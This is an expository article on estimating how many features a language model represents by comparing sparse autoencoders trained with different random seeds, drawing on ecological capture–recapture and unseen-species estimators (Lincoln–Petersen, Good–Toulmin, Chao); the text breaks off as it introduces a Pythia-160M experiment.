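# Estimating how many features a neural network has from the disagreement between sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

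## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the question of how many features exist

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another network as a sum of a few directions, picked from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use SAEs to look for features, which are properties that a network represents internally, such as that a text is in French or mentions a dog. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in current language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, later trained an SAE with 16 million directions on the internal activity of GPT-4.

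Two SAEs trained on the same activity of the same network learn partly different sets of directions, even if they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Ecologists use capture–recapture methods to estimate how many species two surveys of a wood both missed, based on how much the two species lists overlap. The overlap between SAEs might similarly provide information about how many features a network has.

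### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token from one layer to the next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Its length, d, depends on the architecture and is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model. At some points in the network, each number is the output of a single neuron, so one could try to interpret the network by studying each neuron separately.

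This mostly fails, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest models, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than d features, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up the features that overlap with it. The resulting error stays small as long as features are sparse, with few active on any one input.

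When a network has more features than neurons, different combinations of features can produce the same activation vector. Suppose there are two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0) for A, (0.6, 0.8) for B and (0, 1) for C. The first neuron responds to A and B, and the second to B and C. The activation vector (0.6, 0.8) could mean that B is present at strength 1, or that A is present at strength 0.6 and C at 0.8. If features are rare, B alone is a better guess than A and C together.

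Shi and colleagues caution that neurons also look polysemantic when the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neuron axes, even without superposition. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not show that a network has more features than dimensions. Theory does not give a useful upper limit either. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that a layer can store and give back may be exponential, but this does not tell us how much of that capacity any real network uses.

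### How an SAE encodes and reconstructs

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes two things, a list of latent activations z and a reconstruction x̂:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here z has F entries, one for each latent, and F is usually much larger than d. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which detects a pattern in the activation, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which is scaled by the latent's entry in z and added to the reconstruction. The F decoder vectors form the dictionary. The function σ keeps the entries of z non-negative and mostly zero, and the two b terms are learned offsets.

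In the older design σ is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number by zero, and training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the experimenter chooses. In the two-neuron example, both readings of (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is λ for B alone and 1.4λ for A and C together, so training pushes towards a dictionary that contains B.

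The L1 penalty also shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao and colleagues therefore used the TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. Most of the multi-seed experiments use TopK, and the choice of activation function σ affects how closely SAEs trained with different seeds agree.

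The experimenter picks F before training, so counting the latents in a finished dictionary gives no information about the number of features in the network. Shi and colleagues distinguish the unknown number of features, the known width of the activation vector and the chosen width of the dictionary, which are easy to confuse. F also overstates how many latents are in use, because some stop activating during training and are then dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures, and 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE after they added an extra loss term and matched the encoder's starting weights to the decoder's.

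### What a seed changes

A pseudo-random number generator sets the initial values of W_enc and W_dec, and the seed is the integer that starts the generator. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. An SAE's loss is not convex and has many local minima, so training from two different starting points can lead to different solutions of similar quality. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the disagreement between seeds to this non-convexity. They suspect that TopK makes the problem worse because the function jumps whenever a latent enters or leaves the top k.

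If a training program uses the same seed to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, runs with different seeds differ in both their starting weights and the order in which they see the activations. The two largest multi-seed experiments avoid this difference in order. Paulo and Belrose gave all their SAEs the same data in the same order, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fixed the sampling of activations with a separate seed that all runs shared. Both experiments therefore measure only the effect of the starting weights, a narrower source of variation than the word "independent" suggests.

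Sharing a seed can also make SAEs agree in ways that are mistaken for a finding about the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They think this probably helped an earlier study align features between adjacent layers of those models.

### Matching latents from two runs

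The latents of an SAE have no inherent order. Paulo and Belrose point out that permuting the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way changes the positions of the latents but leaves the SAE's function and features the same. A comparison between runs must therefore begin by working out which latents correspond.

The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most studies count two latents as a match from about 0.7 upwards, an angle of roughly 46 degrees or less. Suppose that two runs have three latents each, with these (invented) similarities between their decoder vectors:

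| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **a2** | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **a3** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the left-hand run with the most similar latent in the right-hand run. Latents a1 and a2 both pair with b1, and a3 pairs with b3. All three similarities exceed 0.7, so the shared fraction, the share of one dictionary's latents with a match in the other, is 3 out of 3. Matching from right to left gives 2 out of 3, because b2's similarity to every left-hand latent is at most 0.30.

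Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, allows each latent only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. With three latents on each side, there are six possible pairings. The best matches a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3, for a total of 2.05. But a2 and b2 have a similarity of only 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the result is two matches and one unmatched latent on each side. This method can also leave a latent unmatched when it has a close counterpart. If the similarity of a1 and b2 were 0.40 instead of 0.30, the best pairing would match a2 with b1 and a1 with b2, for a total of 2.09, and a1 would count as unmatched even though its similarity to b1 is 0.92.

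Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours on the decoder vectors, which takes much less computation and gives each latent its own score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a "fraction paired", based on nearest neighbours, and a stricter count of "shared features", which follows Paulo and Belrose.

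In practice the two methods seem to agree closely. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with Hungarian matching, the latents matched under both rules made up 97.8% of those matched under either, and Paulo and Belrose also found their shared fraction essentially unchanged. Cases like a2 must therefore be uncommon in real dictionaries, but they still complicate counting, because a feature with two latents in the same run is counted twice.

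### A partial sample, or no list at all

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from the hope of listing every feature in a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream, in which a complete list of the model's features, in human terms, would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviours such as deception. Paulo and Belrose quote an earlier wording of the goal, to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". To give such a guarantee, researchers would need to know how many features are missing from their list.

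Now suppose two runs with 3,000 latents each share 1,000 of them. One interpretation is that the network has a long list of features and each run found only some of them. The two dictionaries together then contain 5,000 different features, and the simplest survey estimate, the product of the two sample sizes divided by the overlap, puts the full list at 9,000. The other interpretation is that no such list exists. Each run divides the same activations in its own way, a third run would divide them differently again, and the estimate of 9,000 doesn't count anything in the network.

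Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most explicit case for a list of features. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions, with only a limited number active at once, that the directions overlap little enough for the features to be read back, and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. They then prove that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces every vector, and that any smaller dictionary that does so must use at least twice as many directions on some inputs. They call the directions in this unique set atoms. The proof depends on these assumptions, as they acknowledge, and one could instead take the disagreement between seeds as evidence that the assumptions are false.

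They reply with a further theorem, the "recovery principle". An SAE too small to hold the whole list approximately recovers the atoms that are most prevalent in the training data, provided its sparsity is suitable and its loss is close enough to the best possible. SAEs trained with different seeds could then disagree about the rarer atoms even though the list is fixed. But the survey estimate could also be too low. If every run recovered the same 3,000 common atoms and none of the rare ones, the overlap would be complete and the estimate would be 3,000, however long the list. Peng and colleagues treat the true number of atoms as unknown and probably very large.

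Paulo and Belrose conclude from the low overlap between seeds that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space but not an exhaustive list of features. They prefer to think of categories that can be repeatedly subdivided. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points to feature splitting, in which several finer latents in a larger SAE replace a single latent from a small one. For example, a latent for base64 text (binary data written as characters) split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. If splitting can continue indefinitely, the number of features depends on how finely one chooses to divide them.

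Gerasimov and colleagues take an intermediate position. The latents that rarely reappear across their runs together lie in a lower-dimensional region of activation space that does reappear. Similarly, two people asked to draw perpendicular axes on a tabletop would agree on the surface but seldom draw the same axes. The number of dimensions in such a region is a property of the network, but the number of directions found depends on how many runs one trains. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

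The overlap between two runs is the same under all of these accounts. Using it to estimate the number of unseen features requires assuming that an unmatched latent is a feature the other run missed.

### Runs as surveys

On that assumption, comparing sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds corresponds to capture–recapture in field surveys. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict, describes capture–recapture as combining several partial samples of one closed population, which nobody joins or leaves between samples, and tracking which individuals appear in which sample.

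| Field survey | SAE experiment | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | One run | Runs share their training data |
| A sighting | A latent | The experimenter fixes the number of latents in advance |
| A species | A feature | Features may not form a countable set |
| Identifying a sighting | Matching two latents | The result depends on a similarity threshold |
| A closed population | One layer of a frozen network | None: the network does not change between runs |

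The population of features is closed more strictly than the population of birds in any wood could be. But the dictionary's fixed size has no good counterpart in fieldwork. A dictionary has only F places, so each feature that takes one leaves fewer for the others, whereas seeing a robin does not stop an observer from seeing a wren.

Detection probability also carries over, as the chance p that a feature appears in the dictionary of a new run. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate p by choosing one run as an anchor and computing, for each of its latents, the share of the other runs that contain a match. This reappearance rate is defined only for latents in the anchor run, so features that are easy to find are over-represented. A feature that almost every run misses will rarely be in the anchor dictionary, so it will rarely be scored.

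### Published work on the estimate

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the number of SAE features. On 5 December 2026, six searches of arXiv and one of the wider web, using the terms capture–recapture, Lincoln–Petersen, Chao, Good–Turing, unseen species and accumulation curve, found no paper that applies any of these methods to SAEs. Totals derived from the published overlaps are therefore new calculations that have not been peer reviewed.

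The closest statistical tool comes from outside interpretability. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) considers samples that each contain a set of features, where each feature has its own unknown probability of appearing, and estimates what the samples so far have missed. This fits SAE runs better than the classical species model, in which each sample is a single animal, because each run produces many features. But the model also assumes that features appear independently, which is not quite true of an SAE because its dictionary has a fixed size.

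Interpretability research on seeds has focused on which latents reappear across runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts this from six statistics of a single run, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) draws 128 features from each of five SAEs and tests which of them carry over to all four other seeds. In three settings, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (58%) of the 640 features did. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a statistical procedure for limiting false discoveries to an SAE's latents, which addresses features wrongly included in the list rather than features missing from it.

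Two experiments come closer to a count. Paulo and Belrose tracked how the share of latents unique to one run fell as they added runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs and removed the duplicates to build better SAEs from what remained. Both experiments produce the kind of data ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet observed.

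## How field surveys estimate the species they missed

Two botanists who survey the same plot on the same day usually come back with different lists of plants. In Switzerland, pairs of observers independently recorded every vascular plant species they found on 224 marked plots over seven years. *Observer‐driven pseudoturnover in vegetation monitoring is context‐dependent* reports that pseudoturnover, the apparent change in species that comes from the observers alone, averaged 29% between their raw lists. The usual formula divides the number of species that only one observer recorded by the sum of the lengths of the two lists. If both lists have 100 species and share 71, each has 29 that the other lacks, so pseudoturnover is 58/200, or 29%. For lists of equal length, pseudoturnover is therefore one minus the fraction of each list that is shared.

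The Swiss figure is not unusual. *Reduktion der Bearbeitereffekte bei der Analyse von Vegetationserhebungen* (2023), a German article on reducing observer effects, cites a literature review in which two observers of one plot disagreed on up to 30% of the species. This worries ecologists because such disagreement between surveys made years apart looks like real change. Morrison, Leis and DeBacker (2020), in *Interobserver error in grassland vegetation surveys*, found that observers overlooked species at a rate of 18.6%. After allowing for that, they estimated the real change in species over four years at only 12.1%.

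### Absent, or present and missed

A species that is not on a list may be absent from the site, or it may be there and the observer missed it. Repeat visits can help separate these cases, using the occupancy model of MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*. Suppose a species lives at a site with probability ψ, and an observer who visits an occupied site on visit t records it with detection probability p_t. Write 1 for a visit that recorded the species and 0 for a visit that did not. The history 01010 then has probability

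$$\psi\,(1-p_1)\,p_2\,(1-p_3)\,p_4\,(1-p_5)$$

The species must live at this site, because the model assumes that nobody records a species that is absent. A history of 00000 can come about in two ways, so its probability has two terms:

$$\psi\prod_{t=1}^{5}(1-p_t) + (1-\psi)$$

If ψ = 0.5 and p = 0.3 on every visit, an occupied site gives five blank visits with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A site with five blanks then has a 14% chance of being occupied, and a site with only two blanks has a 33% chance. In practice ψ and p are both unknown, but p can be estimated because the histories with at least one 1 show how often observers miss a species that is there. The estimates are the values of ψ and p that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the histories.

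MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to volunteers' records of frog and toad calls at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%), with an average of about nine visits per site. The model estimated that the toads occupied 49% of sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, which are loud and common frogs, it raised the figure only from 83% to 85%. The correction is large only when detection is poor, which is also when it is least certain. In simulations with at least five visits per site, the estimates were reasonable when p, the probability of detecting a species that is present on a single visit, was at least 0.3. With two visits, p had to be at least 0.5. When p was low, the model sometimes estimated that the species occupied every site.

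In an occupancy study, researchers choose the sites beforehand, so they know how many had no detections. A list of species doesn't include those that every survey missed, and researchers want to know how many there are. Similarly, a set of SAE runs doesn't show how many features every run missed. Capture–recapture methods try to estimate the number of missed species from the species that were detected.

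### Two surveys: the Lincoln–Petersen estimate

Let N be the unknown number of species in a wood. One survey lists n₁ of them, another lists n₂, and m species are on both lists. If the second survey is a fair sample, the share of its species that the first survey also found, m/n₂, should be close to the share of all species that the first survey found, n₁/N. Setting the two shares equal and solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

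$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For two lists of equal length n with a shared fraction s, the estimated total is n/s. Two lists of 100 plants with 71 in common give an estimate of 141 species. Together the observers saw 129, so they would both have missed about 12.

The estimate assumes that the population is fixed. If some species leave and others arrive between the surveys, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. The estimate also assumes that the surveys are independent, so that recording a species in one makes it neither more nor less likely to be recorded in the other. A second observer who has read the first one's notes will repeat many of the entries, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. A third assumption is that every species has the same detection probability. This is false in almost every real survey and is discussed at more length below.

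Finally, observers must identify species correctly. If two observers give the same plant different names, a real match is lost, and losing a fifth of the matches raises the estimate by a quarter. Observers can also record species that are not there, though Morrison, in *Nonsampling error in vegetation surveys*, notes that the usual ways of measuring observer error are strongly biased against detecting these false positives.

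Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, used overlap in a setting that resembles the comparison of SAEs more closely than a botanical survey does. They wanted to estimate how many causes and effects people recognise in total, using three collections of statements such as that a virus causes sickness. Because the collections describe the same thing in different words, Berenberg and Bagrow turned each description into a vector and counted two descriptions as the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. From the overlap they estimated about 293,000 causes and effects, of which the three collections contained 5.8%. A stricter threshold would find fewer matches and give a larger total.

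The simple formula is biased for small samples, so Berenberg and Bagrow used a version by Webster and Kemp:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1-m+1)(n_2-m+1)}{m} + n_1 + n_2 - m$$

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{(n_1-m+1)(n_2-m+1)(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m^2(m-1)}$$

The second line gives the variance of the estimate. For two lists of 50 species with 25 in common, the estimate is 102 with a standard error of 11, while the simple formula gives 100. The derivation assumes the surveyors caught as many species as they could rather than stopping at a preset number. SAE runs do not meet this condition because their dictionary size is set beforehand.

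### Corbet's butterflies

A long survey contains more information than an overlap, because it also shows how often each species turned up. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce the part of his table that covers species trapped up to 15 times:

| Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species |
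|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back for another two years. Fisher gave an answer, which Good and Toulmin improved in 1956. Their method adds and subtracts the species counts in turn:

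$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - \dots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

The alternating signs follow from the assumption that captures of a species arrive at random at a steady rate. Suppose a species yields λ captures in two years on average. It stays out of the traps for the first two years with probability e^(−λ) and turns up in the next two with probability 1 − e^(−λ). The chance that it is a new discovery on the second trip is the product of the two, which one can expand as a series:

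$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda}) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots$$

On the right-hand side, e^(−λ)λ is the probability of exactly one capture on the first trip, e^(−λ)λ²/2! is the probability of exactly two, and so on. Summing these probabilities over all species gives the expected numbers of species caught once, twice and so on. Corbet's table contains an observed value for each, so the estimate doesn't require knowing λ for any species or how many species there are.

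Write f₁ for the number of species caught once, f₂ for the number caught twice, and so on. For a return trip t times as long as the original, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

$$\hat{U}(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

The formula works up to t = 1 but becomes unstable beyond that. At t = 2, each of the six species that Corbet trapped 15 times gets a weight of 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The formula then predicts 8,388 new species from the table above, but leaving out those six species changes the prediction to minus 188,220. Orlitsky and colleagues stabilized the series by shrinking the weights of its later terms. Their estimators stay accurate for trips up to roughly log n times as long as the original, where n is the number of specimens. The team also proved that no method can stay accurate for much longer trips for every possible population.

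In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) proved that for trips up to the length of the original, the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is at most twice the best achievable. He also derived prediction intervals. For a doubled effort, the estimated variance is the number of species seen plus the number predicted. The table has 435 species, so a 95% interval extends at least 44 species either side of the predicted 75, and it would be wider if the table included the species that Corbet trapped more than 15 times.

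Eriksson distinguishes how much one will discover from how much one could discover. The estimate of 75 species covers only what a two-year return trip would add. It excludes butterflies too rare to appear in four years of trapping.

### Coverage and the Chao lower bound

Good and Alan Turing had earlier estimated the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species as f₁/n, the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of specimens. Subtracting this from one estimates the coverage, which is the share of the population that belongs to species already seen. The species in Corbet's table account for 2,029 of his butterflies, and he saw 118 of the species only once, so the estimated chance that his next butterfly would be a new species was less than 118/2,029, or 5.8%. His estimated coverage was therefore above 94%.

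Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, show that the mean squared error of this estimate, f₁/n, is at most 5/(n−2), however common or rare the species are. They also cite a sharper bound of 1/n by Robbins, which for 2,029 butterflies corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The Good–Toulmin formula is less stable, they explain, because removing one specimen changes f₁/n only slightly, but the formula's large alternating weights amplify such a change in a long extrapolation.

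High coverage does not mean that few species are missing. If all species were equally common, one could divide the number seen by the coverage, which would give at most 27 unseen species for the butterflies. But unseen species tend to be rare, so many of them can fit into a small share of the population. Cecconi, Gandolfi and Sastri (2008), in *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population*, discuss a correction by Chao and Lee:

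$$\hat{N} = \frac{S}{C} + \frac{f_1}{C}\,\gamma^2$$

Here S is the number of species seen, C is the coverage, and γ² is the variance of the species' proportions divided by the square of their mean. If γ² were 1, the extra term would add about 125 butterfly species. But γ² depends on the proportions of all species, including those nobody has seen. Chao and Lee estimate it from a preliminary guess of the total, and Cecconi and colleagues think the result is too sensitive to errors in that guess. Their own method does better in simulations, but it cannot handle γ² above 1, and they believe existing methods share this limit.

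Anne Chao's lower bound avoids the problem by asking for less. It gives the smallest number of unseen species that is compatible with f₁ and f₂. Under the same random-capture assumption as before, the expected number of unseen species is the sum of e^(−λ) over all species, the expected f₁ is the sum of λe^(−λ), and the expected f₂ is half the sum of λ²e^(−λ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Applied to these sums, it gives

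$$\left(\sum \lambda e^{-\lambda}\right)^2 \le \left(\sum e^{-\lambda}\right)\left(\sum \lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}\right)$$

and therefore, writing f₀ for the number of unseen species,

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For the butterflies this is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94. The two sides are equal if every species has the same λ. The more λ varies between species, the further the true number can lie above the bound. The inequality holds for expected values, so the estimate from one sample can still be too high by chance, especially if f₂ is small.

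### From single catches to whole lists

Many surveys produce one list per visit, which records each species as present or absent. Here f₁ is the number of species on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two. With T lists, the probability that a species with detection probability p appears on none of them is (1−p)^T. Repeating the Cauchy–Schwarz argument with these probabilities gives almost the same bound:

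$$f_0 \ge \frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

With two lists of equal length n and overlap m, f₁ is 2(n−m) and f₂ is m, so Chao's bound becomes (n−m)²/m. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate implies the same number of unseen species. If some species are easier to detect than others, this number is a minimum estimate.

Good–Turing also applies to species lists. If f₁ species each appear on exactly one of T lists, each is equally likely to be on any of the lists, so about f₁/T species were new on the most recent list, and the next list should add slightly fewer. Ecologists plot the number of distinct species against the number of lists as an accumulation curve, and f₁/T estimates the slope at the end of the curve.

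The Good–Toulmin sum does not transfer as easily. It assumes that captures are scattered at random, so a species with a high capture rate has an odd number of captures about as often as an even number. But a species that appears on every list has exactly T sightings, which adds 1 to the prediction if T is odd and subtracts 1 if T is even. Hundreds of such species shift the prediction by hundreds in the same direction, which makes it useless.

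Eriksson's version for lists avoids this by treating the number of lists as random too, which averages over odd and even values. He drops the assumption, common in earlier work, that the species on a list appear independently of each other. His extreme case is a set of animals that all live in one cave, so an expedition discovers either all of them or none. Some limit is necessary, so he assumes that no list has more than B species. For a doubled effort, his bound on the typical error, as a share of the most new species that could appear, is the square root of 2/T. That is 45% for ten lists, whether each has 50 species or 50,000. Eriksson considers it an open problem to find satisfactory prediction intervals for strongly dependent lists.

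### Three years of North American birds

Volunteers for the North American Breeding Bird Survey record birds across the continent every year. Kurtz (2013), in *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture*, treated the years 2009, 2010 and 2011 as three lists of the species north of Mexico:

| Years with a record | Species |
|---|---|
| All three | 581 |
| 2009 and 2010 only | 13 |
| 2009 and 2011 only | 11 |
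| 2010 and 2011 only | 10 |
| 2009 only | 18 |
| 2010 only | 10 |
| 2011 only | 21 |

The lists contain 664 species in total, of which 49 appear in only one year and 34 in exactly two. If the survey had stopped after 2010, its two lists would have had 623 and 614 species, with 594 in common, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would have been 644. The observers had already seen 643 species by then, so the formula implies that they had missed one, but they found 21 more in 2011.

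The Chao bound for all three lists is (2/3) × 49²/(2 × 34), or about 24 unseen species. On average, one year's list has 620 species, two years' lists combined have 648, and all three combined have 664, so the accumulation curve still rises by 16 species in the third year. The Good–Toulmin sum predicts 49 − 34 + 581, or 596 new species in the next three years. This is absurd, because 581 of that total comes from adding the number of species that turned up every year.

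Kurtz used a more elaborate model that lets the chance of detection vary between species. He ranked the species by how often observers had recorded them in the three years, then fitted a separate statistical model around each of the 150 least-recorded ones, giving most weight to species of similar rank. Each model can allow for dependence between particular years and predicts how many species of that rank observers missed in all three years. The predictions add up to 28.8 unseen species, with a 95% interval from 12.4 to 30,986. Kurtz connects the high upper end to species with detection probabilities near zero. If species have a 1% chance of ever being seen, about 99 are missed for each one recorded, and a small error in the 1% greatly changes the estimated total.

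Kurtz checked his estimate against the survey's earlier years. The records from 1997 to 2008 contain 40 species that do not appear in 2009 to 2011, which he calls a similar order of magnitude to his estimate. This supports the estimate only loosely, because some species may have moved into or out of the region over the twelve additional years, so the 40 need not all have been present in 2009. Kurtz limited his analysis to three years because the assumption of a fixed population may fail over longer spans. The count also excludes any bird species that the survey missed in all fifteen years.

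### What unequal detection does to the estimate

The estimate from the 2009 and 2010 lists was slightly off because most bird species are so easy to find that they appear every year. These species make the overlap between the lists large, and a large overlap leads the formula to estimate that observers missed very few species, even though they regularly miss the rare ones.

One can work out the size of this error. Let each species have its own detection probability p, the same in both surveys, with mean p̄ and variance Var(p) across species. Each list then has about Np̄ species. A species is on both lists with probability p², so the expected overlap is N times the mean of p², which is

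$$m \approx N\left(\bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)\right) = N\bar{p}^{\,2}\left(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2\right)$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean. Dividing the product of the list lengths by this overlap gives

$$\hat{N} \to \frac{N}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}$$

Since CV² cannot be negative, differences in detectability can only lower the estimate. The estimate omits a fifth of the species when the standard deviation of the detection probability is half the mean, and half of them when the two are equal. Longer surveys reduce this bias if they raise the detection probability of rare species and so lower the CV, but examining more species of the same kind does not.

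The direction of the error depends on whether the same species are easy to find in both surveys. If each species has separate detection probabilities p₁ and p₂, the estimate tends to N times the product of their means, divided by the mean of their product. Two surveys that specialise in different species, say one by day and one by night, share fewer species than they would by chance, so the estimate is too high. If the two probabilities are uncorrelated across species, the estimate tends to N, so the formula doesn't require all species to be equally easy to detect.

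### The same data from populations of different size

One could use the formula to correct the bias if one could measure the CV, but the CV depends on the species nobody found. For example, one wood might have 100 species, each with p = 0.5, and another might have 300, about 22 with p = 1 and 278 with p = 0.1. In both woods, a survey records 50 species on average and two surveys share 25, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 100. That is correct for the first wood but only a third of the true number for the second, where CV² is 2. The standard error of 11 from the Webster–Kemp formula does not include this error, because it measures only chance variation in which species the surveys record.

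A third survey would tell these woods apart. The wood with 100 species should have 12.5 on all three lists, and the wood with 300 should have 22.5. But there are other woods that three surveys cannot separate:

| | 300 species | 800 species |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 22 at p = 1, 278 at p = 0.1 | 22 at p = 1, 69 at p = 0.2, 709 at p = 0.02 |
| On one list | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| On two lists | 7.5 | 7.5 |
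| On all three | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| On none | 202.5 | 702.5 |

The compositions are rounded to whole species, but the exact values give both woods the same expected counts. Three surveys determine the sums of p, p² and p³ over all species. The number of species is the sum of p⁰, since each species contributes 1, and no survey measures that sum. T surveys determine T such sums, but many populations of different sizes can generally share the same T sums. The Chao bound for the counts in the table is 202.5, which is exactly right for the smaller wood and 500 too low for the larger.

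*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that this is a general problem. Reasonable models of how detection varies can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different size, so an analyst cannot tell which model is right even with a very large sample. Ruling out species that are almost impossible to detect does not solve the problem. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) found that it remains even if every detection probability is above some positive minimum, as in the woods above, where none is below 0.02.

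Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) questioned how widely Link's result applies. *On Identifiability in Capture-Recapture Models* gives a criterion for when the data determine how detection varies, and shows that they do within certain families of distributions. This is compatible with Link's result, because he had already accepted that the total can be identifiable within one family. Choosing the family is the difficulty, because two that fit the data equally well can give different totals.

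Farcomeni and Tardella argued in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (2009) that Link's difficulty comes from working only with the species that were seen, and they proposed a fuller likelihood that includes the unknown total. However, in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2012), they showed that the resulting estimate of the undetected share converges to the sharpest lower bound the data allow. Their method gives a single estimate, but without further assumptions it is again a minimum. An upper limit has to come from outside the lists, for example from knowledge about how rare the rarest species can be.

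Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, distinguish between taking more samples from one fixed population and letting the population and the sample grow together. Three surveys of a larger wood with the same mix of common and rare species would give smoother counts but leave the same ambiguity. More surveys of the same wood add new information, because each one measures another sum and gives the rare species another chance to appear, but progress can be slow. After 100 surveys of the wood with 800 species, about 94 of the 709 hardest to find would still be missing from every list.

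## Nine dictionaries trained on one layer of Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same activations, varying only the starting weights, and compared every pair. The activations were the outputs of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network) is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Each SAE used TopK and had 32,768 latents, about 43 for each of the activation vector's 768 dimensions. The SAEs learned from the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection that the research group EleutherAI had used to train Pythia.

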